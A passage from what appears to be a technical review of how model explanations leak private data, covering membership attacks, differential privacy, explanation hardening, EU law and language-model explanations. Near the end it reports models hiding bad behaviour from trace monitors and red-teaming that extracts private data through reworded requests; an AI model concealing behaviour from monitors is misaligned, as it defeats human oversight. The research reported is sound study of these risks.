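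The explanations got worse by more than one would expect from these figures. The random compression made the prototypes hard to read, and they became clearer only when the researchers removed it and relaxed ε to 5.2. On the hospital data, strong privacy spread the weights over many more medical tests, so it was less clear which ones mattered. Heatmaps from a private neural network were no better, and at ε = 2 Harder and colleagues could hardly see any connection between the heatmap and the image.

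### The cost in accuracy and explanation quality

Patel and colleagues measured larger losses of accuracy when they trained neural networks privately on smaller datasets.

| Data | Training records | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 35,000 | 83.6% | 81% | 74% | 52% |
| Faces | 8,510 | 84.3% | 80% | 62% | 51% |

At ε = 0.5, the model for film reviews was barely better than chance, and the pixels marked as important in an example face were scattered at random. At weaker privacy levels, the explanation began to highlight the area around the lips. Models with strong privacy were also harder to explain because their outputs varied erratically between similar inputs. Patel and colleagues' explainer would therefore have to use more of the reference records' privacy budget to reach the same quality.

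Training a model with differential privacy can change its explanations even when its accuracy stays about the same. Manna and Sett trained three kinds of network to recognise tuberculosis and pneumonia in chest X-rays, both without differential privacy and with it, at ε from 0.4 to 10. Most of the private models were about as accurate as the ordinary ones. The researchers then compared the private and ordinary models' explanations for images that both classified the same way. For integrated gradients and a related form of SHAP, more than 45% of the pixels had scores with opposite signs, close to the 50% that random signs would give. For input gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the average Kendall correlation between the two models' positive scores never exceeded 0.32.

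Manna and Sett conclude that such explainers don't seem suitable for private models. Their results don't establish this, because a private model may use different evidence than an ordinary one, and a faithful explainer should then show it. Two ordinary networks trained from different random starts might also differ, so we would need to compare them to tell how much of the difference privacy causes. Manna and Sett also report agreement of 50% or less in about three in ten of their comparisons, which is puzzling because two models that are each about 96% accurate must agree on at least 92% of images.

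### Adding active learning

Ezzeddine and colleagues combined private training with active learning, which starts from a small random sample and repeatedly adds the records for which the model's predictions are least certain. A model can't memorise a record it wasn't trained on, so using fewer records should expose fewer people.

On the brain-signal data, the combined method was 82% to 91% accurate for ε between 1 and 10, compared with 82% to 90% for private training alone and 96% for ordinary training. It used between 56% and 79% of the training records. Choosing the records first and training privately afterwards was worse, at 66% to 86%. On a second dataset, which predicts a person's location from Wi-Fi signals, the combined method's accuracy stayed between 56% and 58% for ε from 1 to 5, then jumped to 91% at ε = 10, while the accuracy of private training alone rose steadily from 40% to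 86%.

The selection may also leak information. One person's record can affect which other records the model selects, and noise in the training steps doesn't hide that selection.

The table shows how private training alone affected the membership attack on the brain-signal model.

| ε | Model's accuracy | Attack's accuracy without counterfactuals | Attack's accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
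| No privacy | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals can substantially weaken the protection of differential privacy. A more precise reading is that they protected the model but not the explainer, NICE, so the model's guarantee never covered the counterfactuals. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the guarantee fails, though it does show how much a bank can lose by overlooking this gap.

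The attack figures are also hard to interpret. At ε = 1, an attacker could reach 74% accuracy by reversing every answer. The guarantee allows at most 73% when members and non-members are equally common, so the test groups were probably unequal. With the combined method at ε = 3, the attack missed 54% of members without counterfactuals and 14% with them. The study doesn't give the false-positive rates, so the attack may have missed fewer members only because it labelled more people as members.

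Privacy had little effect on how far the counterfactuals were from the original records. For the brain signals, the average distance stayed between 5.8 and 6.2 under private training alone. This distance doesn't show whether people would find the recommended changes useful.

### What private training leaves exposed

Private training doesn't protect query records such as the loan applicant's form. Even if the noise changed the model's weight on income from 0.010 to 0.011, a stranger could find the new weight through other queries and work out the applicant's income from her SHAP value as before.

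The guarantee also weakens for people who appear more than once. If a borrower has three loans and each is a separate training record, the ε for all three together is three times as large. And differential privacy doesn't hide patterns that hold across the population, so an attacker may still be able to guess an applicant's sex from the explanation.

Private training doesn't keep the model secret either. Two gradient queries would reveal the privately trained loan formula as easily as the original. Adding noise to the explainer may make copying harder, though. Oksuz and colleagues describe earlier work by Ezzeddine's group in which private counterfactuals were still somewhat useful to customers, but an attacker who had them could copy the model only slightly better than one who had no counterfactuals.

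## Other ways to limit what explanations reveal

Private training lowers accuracy and doesn't protect the data in the applicant's own form. A bank can also alter explanations before sending them, train the model to behave similarly on training records and new ones, or control who sees the explanations. These methods don't guarantee a limit on what an attacker could learn about each record, so the evidence for them comes from tests against particular attacks.

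### Clipping, masking and noise

Ben Hmida and colleagues, who attacked 15 explainers, also tried to make them leak less. Five of the explainers, including the input gradient and DeepLIFT, have no settings to adjust, so the researchers change the scores themselves:

1. **Clip.** Scores outside a chosen range move to the nearest end of it, which hides the extreme values that can mark training records.
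2. **Mask.** Scores below a threshold τ become zero, which removes faint patterns.
3. **Add noise.** Each score receives random normal noise with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the bank clips the loan applicant's SHAP values to between −0.08 and 0.08, masks those with an absolute value below 0.05, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
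| Original | −0.10 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| After clipping | −0.08 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| After masking | −0.08 | 0 | +0.06 |
| After one draw of noise | −0.07 | +0.01 | +0.05 |

Her debt counted against her, but the letter now shows it as helping slightly. Her income is still poorly hidden, because a stranger who knows the model's weight for income and the average income would estimate £33,000, close to the true £30,000. The published masking rule would be worse for her. It removes every score below the threshold τ, so a positive τ would remove all the negative scores, which are the reasons for her refusal.

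A search sets the clipping range, τ and σ. Each trial runs a membership attack on the explanations produced with one combination of settings and measures how sensitive those explanations are to small changes in the input. After about 20 trials, the search keeps the combination that best balances low leakage and low sensitivity. For explainers that have their own settings, the search adjusts those instead. For example, SHAP and LIME divide an image into 50 segments by default, and using fewer segments reduces leakage but shows less detail.

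Ben Hmida and colleagues report that these changes cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%. The table shows the share of members their attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It compares the changes ("hardened") with differentially private training at ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 10 for CIFAR-100. ProtoDash explains a prediction by showing typical examples from a dataset.

| Explainer | CIFAR-10: before | CIFAR-10: hardened | CIFAR-10: private training | CIFAR-100: before | CIFAR-100: hardened | CIFAR-100: private training |
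|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 16.4% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ProtoDash | 14.9% | 0.0% | 13.8% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 11.6% |
| Anchors | 45.4% | 14.2% | 41.8% | 43.3% | 20.0% | 62.3% |

Hardening often worked as well as private training and did not require retraining the model, but Anchors still exposed a fifth of the CIFAR-100 members. Private training made the attack on Anchors more successful on CIFAR-100. A guarantee of ε = 10 is too weak to rule out such an increase, though the choice of non-members may also have affected the result.

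The reported average loss of utility is at most 3.3%. "Utility" here means low sensitivity to small changes in the input, so an explanation that never changed would score perfectly. Ben Hmida and colleagues also considered infidelity, but its values varied too much between explainers. Hardening reduced the input gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-100 by 98.7%, which could mean that the maps hardly depend on the image any more.

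Noise alone reduced the attack's success nearly as much as clipping, noise and masking together. For the input gradient on traffic signs, the attack found 5.5% of members before hardening, 1.7% after clipping alone, 0.1% after noise alone and none after all three. Masking alone also stopped the attack but more than doubled the sensitivity.

The search tests each setting against only one trained attack, so a different attack, or the same one retrained on hardened explanations, might find more members. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that attackers can combine repeated noisy explanations, so here too the bank should reuse its first answer when a query is repeated.

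### Training confidence to fall evenly

Liu and colleagues' membership attack disturbs the important parts of an image and records how the model's confidence falls. Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, train the model so that this fall looks alike for members and non-members. They first measured the difference on an ordinary CIFAR-100 model by hiding the most important pixels and computing

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

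where pᵢ is the probability of class i before the change and qᵢ the probability after it. With 10% of the pixels hidden, the average was 2.6 for training images and 2.2 for others. With 20% hidden, it was 4.6 and 3.8.

Training is normal for the first five passes through the data. After that, each step uses the input gradient to find the most important pixels, makes three copies of each image with the top 5%, 10% and 20% hidden, and minimises

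L_CE + λ(L_KL + βL_var)

L_CE is the ordinary training loss, and L_KL is the average KL divergence between the predictions for an image and its copies. L_var is the variance, across a batch of images, of the drop in confidence in the correct label. If confidence drops by 0.40 for one image and 0.20 for another, the variance is 0.01. If it drops by 0.30 for both, the variance is zero, but L_KL still pushes both drops down. The batches contain only training images, so neither penalty directly compares members with non-members. Together, the penalties make the members' drops small and similar, which is meant to make them resemble non-members' drops.

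The full method also flips, rotates and crops the training images at random. The table gives the results of the attack with seven explainers. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. CINIC-10 contains small photographs, and OpenForensics contains real and forged faces.

| Data | Model's accuracy: ordinary | Model's accuracy: TIER | Attack's accuracy: ordinary | Attack's accuracy: TIER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
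| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 77% | 62–66% | 53–56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 42% | 79–87% | 58–60% |
| CINIC-10 | 63% | 62% | 71–74% | 53–56% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 75% | 74% | 78–84% | 52–54% |
| OpenForensics | 70% | 67% | 68–70% | 53–55% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 12% to 37% of members on the traffic signs without TIER, and at most 0.15% with it. On the other datasets, the attack never found more than 1.4% even without TIER, so those tests provide little evidence about whether TIER prevents confident identification.

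Sharma and colleagues also compared TIER with private training at ε = 100, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 40%. This comparison is weak because Ben Hmida and colleagues' private model lost only 10% of its utility on the same dataset at ε = 8, although it had five times as many training images.

TIER uses a form of stability to gain privacy, whereas adversarial training can make membership inference easier. But stability on training images can also reveal which images those were. After training with TIER, hiding 10% of the pixels gave an average KL divergence of 0.12 for members and 0.18 for non-members, reversing the original gap. A standard measure of the distance between two distributions, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap, rose from 0.5 to 0.9. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for images whose predictions are unusually steady.

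Sharma and colleagues' own audit suggests that some membership signal remains. They trained a classifier directly on members and non-members of the defended model's training set, which gives it more information than a real attacker would have. On CIFAR-100 with λ = 7, the classifier was 58% accurate with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 71% and 0.90 without the defence.

TIER's effect on the explanations is harder to judge. One test of faithfulness, which correlates the pixels' scores with changes in the model's output, gave poor results even for the ordinary models (0.00 to 0.11) and lower ones with TIER (−0.07 to 0.04). Sharma and colleagues point out that most maps kept a cosine similarity above 0.80 to the originals, but cosine similarity can stay high even when the ranking of features changes completely.

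Anyone who repeats the work will also have to choose β carefully. *TIER* reports β as 3.0 in one set of results and 0.3 in another. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 cut accuracy on traffic signs from 77% to 43%.

### Counterfactuals that fit several people

Lisa identified Fiona because no one else in the bank's data had Fiona's age, sex and city. Goethals and colleagues prevent this by making the counterfactual k-anonymous, so that its identifying details fit at least k people in the data. With k = 10, the bank might describe Fiona as a woman in her twenties living in the province of Antwerp, if at least ten people match.

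A description broadened to protect privacy may no longer be good advice. Suppose a past borrower earns £47,000, owes £10,000, has been in her job for five years and scores 0.52 under the loan formula. To hide her, the bank changes "five years" to "three to five years". Someone with the same income and debt scores 0.46 after three years and 0.49 after four, so of the three whole-year values, only five leads to a loan. Goethals and colleagues introduced a measure called pureness to check whether broadened explanations remain valid.

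Goethals compared this approach with making the entire dataset k-anonymous before computing explanations. Anonymising only the explanations produced better explanations, because the bank can use its precise data for the search and blur only what it sends.

When a record fits k people, an attacker's chance of identifying the right one can be higher than 1/k. *Why the k in k-anonymity does not reflect any re-identification probability* gives the example of a sample that is 95% women. If a record fits five women and five men, an attacker could reasonably assign a 19% probability to each woman and 1% to each man, instead of 10% to each person. An attacker who knows how the algorithm generalises records can sometimes also recover the original values.

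If all ten women in the matching group are single, Lisa still learns that Fiona is single. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) therefore also measures how many groups have only one value for a sensitive field, and how many counterfactuals exactly match a single record in an outside dataset.

Anonymised counterfactuals protect the people in the bank's data, but not the person asking for an explanation. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) describes schemes that let an applicant find the closest counterfactual while keeping her own details perfectly private from the institution. The schemes also limit what she learns about the institution's database. She could use such a service before applying for a loan, but the bank would still need her details to decide on her application.

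### Protecting the wrong output

Liu and colleagues tested their membership attack against MemGuard, which alters only the model's confidence scores. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 with LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that MemGuard changed the attack's accuracy by at most six percentage points.

Cleaning an explanation doesn't stop an attack that uses only predictions, so Oksuz and colleagues recommend testing each output separately and then all of them together. If a bank offers several kinds of explanation, the test should include an attacker who combines them.

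Even a defence that changes the right output can fail. Yan and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, built an attack that copies an image classifier by training on both its predictions and its explanations. When they applied a simple perturbation to the explanations as a defence, the copy's accuracy changed by only 0.49 percentage points on photographs of house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. The altered explanations evidently kept enough structure for the copy to learn from, and the attack could still use the predictions.

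Hiding more detail in explanations sometimes makes a model harder to copy. With raw gradients, Miura and colleagues needed 2.5 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier to 81% accuracy, while an attack without gradients needed 20 million. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were less useful to the attacker on CIFAR-10, but they did help the attacker on simpler images.

### Matching defences to routes

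Oksuz and colleagues argue that a bank should choose its defences based on how an attacker could obtain an explanation. The table adapts their advice to the five possible routes.

| Route | What the bank can do | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The service releases the explanation | Send less detail, alter the scores and limit queries per verified customer | Attacks that need few queries or use many accounts |
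| The attacker derives it from predictions | Protect the predictions as well and make the model harder to copy | Whatever the remaining predictions reveal |
| Someone else's report leaks | Encrypt reports, restrict and log access, and delete old copies | Reports that customers share themselves |
| An insider has privileged access | Restrict access to the model, training data and audit tools | Misuse by people who need that access |
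| The bank publishes a global surrogate | Test it for leaks before publication | Copies that people have already downloaded |

DeepLeak changes the scores, which addresses only the first route, and its tests cover only membership inference. TIER changes the model, so it may also help when attackers derive their own explanations, but it too protects only training records. Neither method protects an applicant whose letter has been stolen. The bank could try to protect her by adding noise to the scores. Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Allana and Dara that tests this defence against attribute inference.

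Query limits work best against attackers who need many answers. The PRADA system looks for the unusual query patterns that copying a model produces. But Aïvodji and colleagues point out that an attack with few counterfactual queries can resemble normal use, and that one attacker can spread queries across several identities. If each account were limited to ten queries a day, an attacker with one account would need 100 days to make the 1,000 queries used to copy a model of census data, but an attacker with 100 accounts could make them in a day.

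Some models can be copied with far fewer queries. Otto and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover a linear classifier exactly from a small number of well-chosen queries if the service always returns the best possible counterfactual. This conflicts with the advice of Slack and colleagues, who call for the same guarantee to protect against manipulation. Offering several different counterfactuals gives customers more choice, but Aïvodji and colleagues found that it also makes copying easier. Query limits don't help against Babaei and colleagues' attack, which uses counterfactuals that the bank has already sent to other people.

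### What European law requires

A European bank can't always protect its data by refusing to explain its decisions. When a company makes an important decision about someone using only automated means, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a genuine right to an explanation.

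The case concerned a €10-a-month phone contract. According to the Austrian court, the credit agency had sent the customer information that suggested she had very good credit, although its actual assessment had led to her being refused the contract. An expert the court appointed recommended giving her the formula, the value assigned to each of her details, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

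The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

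When the information includes other people's data or trade secrets, a regulator or court decides case by case how much the customer may see. The judgment therefore rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when trade secrets were involved.

The court didn't consider noise or masking, but its reasoning is relevant to both. A bank probably doesn't have to release gradients or exact SHAP values, and it can offer a counterfactual without copying a past borrower's record. But it would struggle to defend noise that made the applicant's debt appear to be a point in her favour when it was a reason for refusal, because the explanation must describe what the bank actually did.

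Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right for people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final choice. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for some, including credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for others. Article 86 is separate from those duties but depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is less clear whether lenders must comply with it before December 2027.

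## Explanations of language models

Some of the findings about images and tables also apply to language models. A language model is a neural network, so its gradients can be unstable, and many language models use the same kind of attention as vision transformers. But limits on the size of a perturbation don't carry over directly. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but the smallest change to a text is to add, remove or replace one token (a word or part of a word). Researchers therefore measure the size of a change to a text by counting edits, and a certificate of robustness to small changes in brightness doesn't apply to a sentence.

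Language models also have their own kinds of explanation, including concepts found inside the model, reasoning the model writes out, and matching passages from its training text. Oksuz and colleagues found little privacy research on text and language-model services. None of the attacks they reviewed uses internal concepts or written reasoning.

### Concepts inside the model

As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder translates these activations, h, into a longer list, z, and back again:

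z = φ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function φ sets most of the entries in z to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ so that ĥ stays close to h. Ideally, each nonzero entry stands for one concept that a person can name, such as debt or unemployment, and the explanation is the list of active concepts.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what share of a sparse autoencoder's most active concepts stayed the same after a change to the text. They tested three open models on texts of 5 to 30 tokens. The overlap fell to roughly 20% to 30% when an attacker chose a single token to alter, and to between 66% and 73% when the researchers replaced one word with a synonym.

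The model's activations seemed to change much less. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect a text's general topic or tone from the activations, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive. After the attacks, these classifiers missed at most 4.5 percentage points more cases. However, a text's details can change while its general topic stays the same, and a new word in a ten-word sentence may add an idea that a faithful explanation should show. The synonym test is better evidence of a problem in the explanations because the meaning hardly changed.

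Replacing a word with a synonym never switched off the strongest concepts that Li and colleagues tracked, or switched on the weakest, so the concepts that changed were probably those in between, near the cut-off that φ applies. For example, if an autoencoder keeps only the two strongest concepts, and three concepts have strengths of 0.90, 0.41 and 0.40, swapping the last two strengths reduces the overlap between the concepts kept before and after to 50%, although neither strength moves by more than 0.01. Similarly, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) changes abruptly when a small change in the inputs reverses which one is larger.

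Li and colleagues suggest removing noise from the concepts or filtering out the unreliable ones, but leave this to future work. Averaging the concepts over several reworded versions of a text, as SmoothGrad averages gradients, might also help.

Other tools describe a language model's activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand.

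These descriptions can reveal facts about the user that nobody stated, such as gender or occupation, if the model can infer them from context. Someone who has the whole conversation could often make the same guess. The risk is greater if the bank stores or shares the description separately from the conversation, as with a SHAP report that reveals an applicant's sex although the form never asked for it.

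Anthropic, the company behind these autoencoders, already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activations into text. But Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work to research that can help with safety sooner. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

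### Reasoning traces and written explanations

A language model can also explain itself in words. Some models do this after answering, if the user asks. Reasoning models work through the problem in a written trace before they answer, and people often read the trace as the reason for the answer.

A model's reasoning trace can leave out much of what determined the answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the traces of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

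A researcher could test whether a written explanation is robust by changing "owes £10,000" to "has debts of £10,000" and checking whether the model still gives the same reasons. Scoring the result is harder than comparing heatmaps, because two texts can give the same reason in different words. The studies below test what models disclose, not whether their reasons stay the same after such a rewording.

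*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) shows that the wording of a request can strongly affect whether a model discloses private data. Otroshi Shahreza gave models the records of three fictional people and told them to reveal personal data only to the person concerned. With reasoning switched off, the larger version of Apertus, a Swiss model, disclosed someone else's data in 4% of cases when the user asked for it directly and in 95% when the user asked the model to correct a wrong value.

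### Personal data in traces

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, gave reasoning models invented profiles with 26 details each, such as age and health conditions. They asked the models whether an assistant should share a given detail in a situation such as booking a restaurant, and told them to use placeholders instead of personal data in their reasoning traces. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of traces contained private data anyway, and at most about 5% contained a placeholder.

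In about three-quarters of the leaks that Green and colleagues examined in reasoning traces, the model simply recalled the private data. For example, when asked about the user's age, a model would write it down before deciding whether to share it. When the researchers lengthened the traces from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers that leaked private data fell by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces that contained private data rose by about 12.

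If only the user sees the reasoning trace, repeating the user's own data in it does little harm. It can be harmful if someone else sees the trace, for example in a stored log or because the assistant is dealing with another company. Hiding the trace helps, but models continued their reasoning in the visible answer in about 6% of cases on average. Attackers could also make a model repeat its trace. In about a quarter of cases, this gave them at least one private detail that they didn't get by extracting the original instructions.

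Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, placed invented personal data in prompts to six models and then asked for it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average leakage from 52% to 86%. The reasoning may not account for all of this increase, because the step-by-step prompt also included instructions to recall the earlier conversation and answer in a set format.

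Otroshi Shahreza's results allow a clearer comparison because they separate leaks in the answer from leaks that appear only in the trace. The table shows how often two of the models disclosed protected data.

| Model | Reasoning off: answer | Reasoning on: answer | Reasoning on: answer or trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 42% | 65% |
| Apertus 8B | 69% | 79% | 87% |

With reasoning on, the reasoning trace added 23 percentage points of leakage for Qwen3 and 8 for Apertus. Reasoning made Qwen3 safer when the trace was hidden but less safe when it was visible, and it made Apertus less safe in both cases.

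Traces can also cause leaks later in a conversation. Otroshi Shahreza removed the other person's record after the first reply but left the earlier trace in the conversation. One model, Olmo 3 7B Think, then repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations.

Even a refusal can reveal something. When asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. If 10% of patients have such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability for a particular patient to

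0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 25%

A filter that looks for names and numbers would not notice this leak.

### Defences for traces

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to repeat personal data in its reasoning. Otroshi Shahreza found that, for every model tested, this didn't significantly reduce the leaks that appeared only in the reasoning trace.

A second option is to filter the output. Ahrend and colleagues compared several filters using a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many leaks a filter catches with how many of its alarms are correct. A leaked credit card number counts nine times as much as a name. GLiNER2, a small model that recognises names and other personal details, had the best average, 0.84. The language model Claude Opus averaged 0.74. It was nearly perfect when filtering the outputs of two models but scored only 0.26 on those of DeepSeek-R1, where simple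 pattern-matching rules did best with 0.64. Ahrend and colleagues didn't test the filters against attackers who try to get past them.

Filtering can also remove the explanation. If the bank deletes "income of £30,000" from the loan applicant's trace, she can't check whether the model used the right figure.

Green and colleagues instead replaced personal data in the trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. As a result, the share of answers without a leak rose by an average of 3 percentage points, but the share of appropriate details that the model passed on fell by an average of 8. *SALT* (2025) proposes adjusting the model's activations during reasoning, which doesn't require retraining.

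Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, retrained models to follow instructions while they reason. The training examples were maths problems with instructions about, for example, the format or style of the reasoning, and none concerned privacy. Training models to follow instructions in their reasoning traces made them follow instructions less well in their answers, so the method uses two small sets of additional weights, one for the trace and one for the answer, and switches between them.

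In the table, privacy is 100% minus the rate of leaks in traces and answers. In one test, models were asked to protect passwords and the information behind them. The other test used conversations that contained private details.

| Model | Passwords: before | Passwords: after | Conversations: before | Conversations: after | Maths accuracy: before | Maths accuracy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
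| Qwen3 1.7B | 42% | 23% | 35% | 43% | 28% | 15% |
| Qwen3 4B | 41% | 54% | 46% | 67% | 41% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 85% | 52% | 66% | 41% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41% | 93% | 56% | 88% | 45% | 28% |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 27% | 52% | 40% | 74% | 35% | 20% |
| Phi 4 14B | 74% | 90% | 48% | 77% | 41% | 26% |

Privacy improved in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but every model lost more than a third of its accuracy in maths. Puerto and colleagues suspect that their small training set caused part of this loss. The test counted only exact copies of private details, so a trace that paraphrased them would have counted as private.

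Controlling what a model writes in its trace can make the trace less useful as an explanation. Baker and colleagues found that models rewarded for satisfying a monitor of their traces can learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Puerto and colleagues cite this finding and, to avoid the problem, trained on examples without such a monitor.

### Tracing an answer to training text

A user may also want to know where a model learned what it wrote. Influence functions answer that question for small image classifiers, but they need too much computation for a model trained on trillions of tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, search for matching text instead. Their tool covers the OLMo models, whose training data are public, and works in four steps:

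1. **Find matches.** The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It has sorted the data alphabetically in advance, so it can search trillions of tokens in about 40 steps, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.
2. **Keep the unusual ones.** It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 10⁻¹⁰. Three that each make up 0.001% give 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter but rarer stretch takes priority.
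3. **Retrieve documents.** It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. **Rank them.** It puts the documents most relevant to the question and answer first.

For one model, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. An AI judge rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned a fact from a page that worded it differently, and the tool would miss that page.

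Exact matching also makes the explanation sensitive to wording. If an answer repeats a 12-word sentence from the training data but replaces the sixth word with a synonym, only a five-word and a six-word stretch still match, and both may be common elsewhere. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this problem in code. When the variables were renamed, OLMoTrace could still trace very short pieces, but it ranked the true source of pieces longer than 15 tokens much lower than a rival method did. OLMoTrace can also return different documents for the same answer, because it picks ten at random when a stretch appears in more than ten.

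OLMoTrace is designed to show training data, whereas most explanations leak it by accident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example in which the matches for an answer about the singer Celine Dion include her date and place of birth. These facts and the documents OLMoTrace displays are public, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can still make personal data easier to find.

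The risk would be much greater if a bank trained a model on its customers' letters and offered the same tool. The tool would show about 80 tokens of the letter with each match, and 500 after a click. Differentially private training would not protect the letters, because the tool reads them directly.

*OLMoTrace* doesn't test a defence for private data. The bank could exclude the letters from the search, but then it couldn't trace any answer that came from them. It could instead highlight the matching words and hide the letters, but a highlight on a long, unusual sentence would still confirm that the sentence was in the training data. Anyone who could get the model to repeat such a sentence could then carry out membership inference with very few errors.
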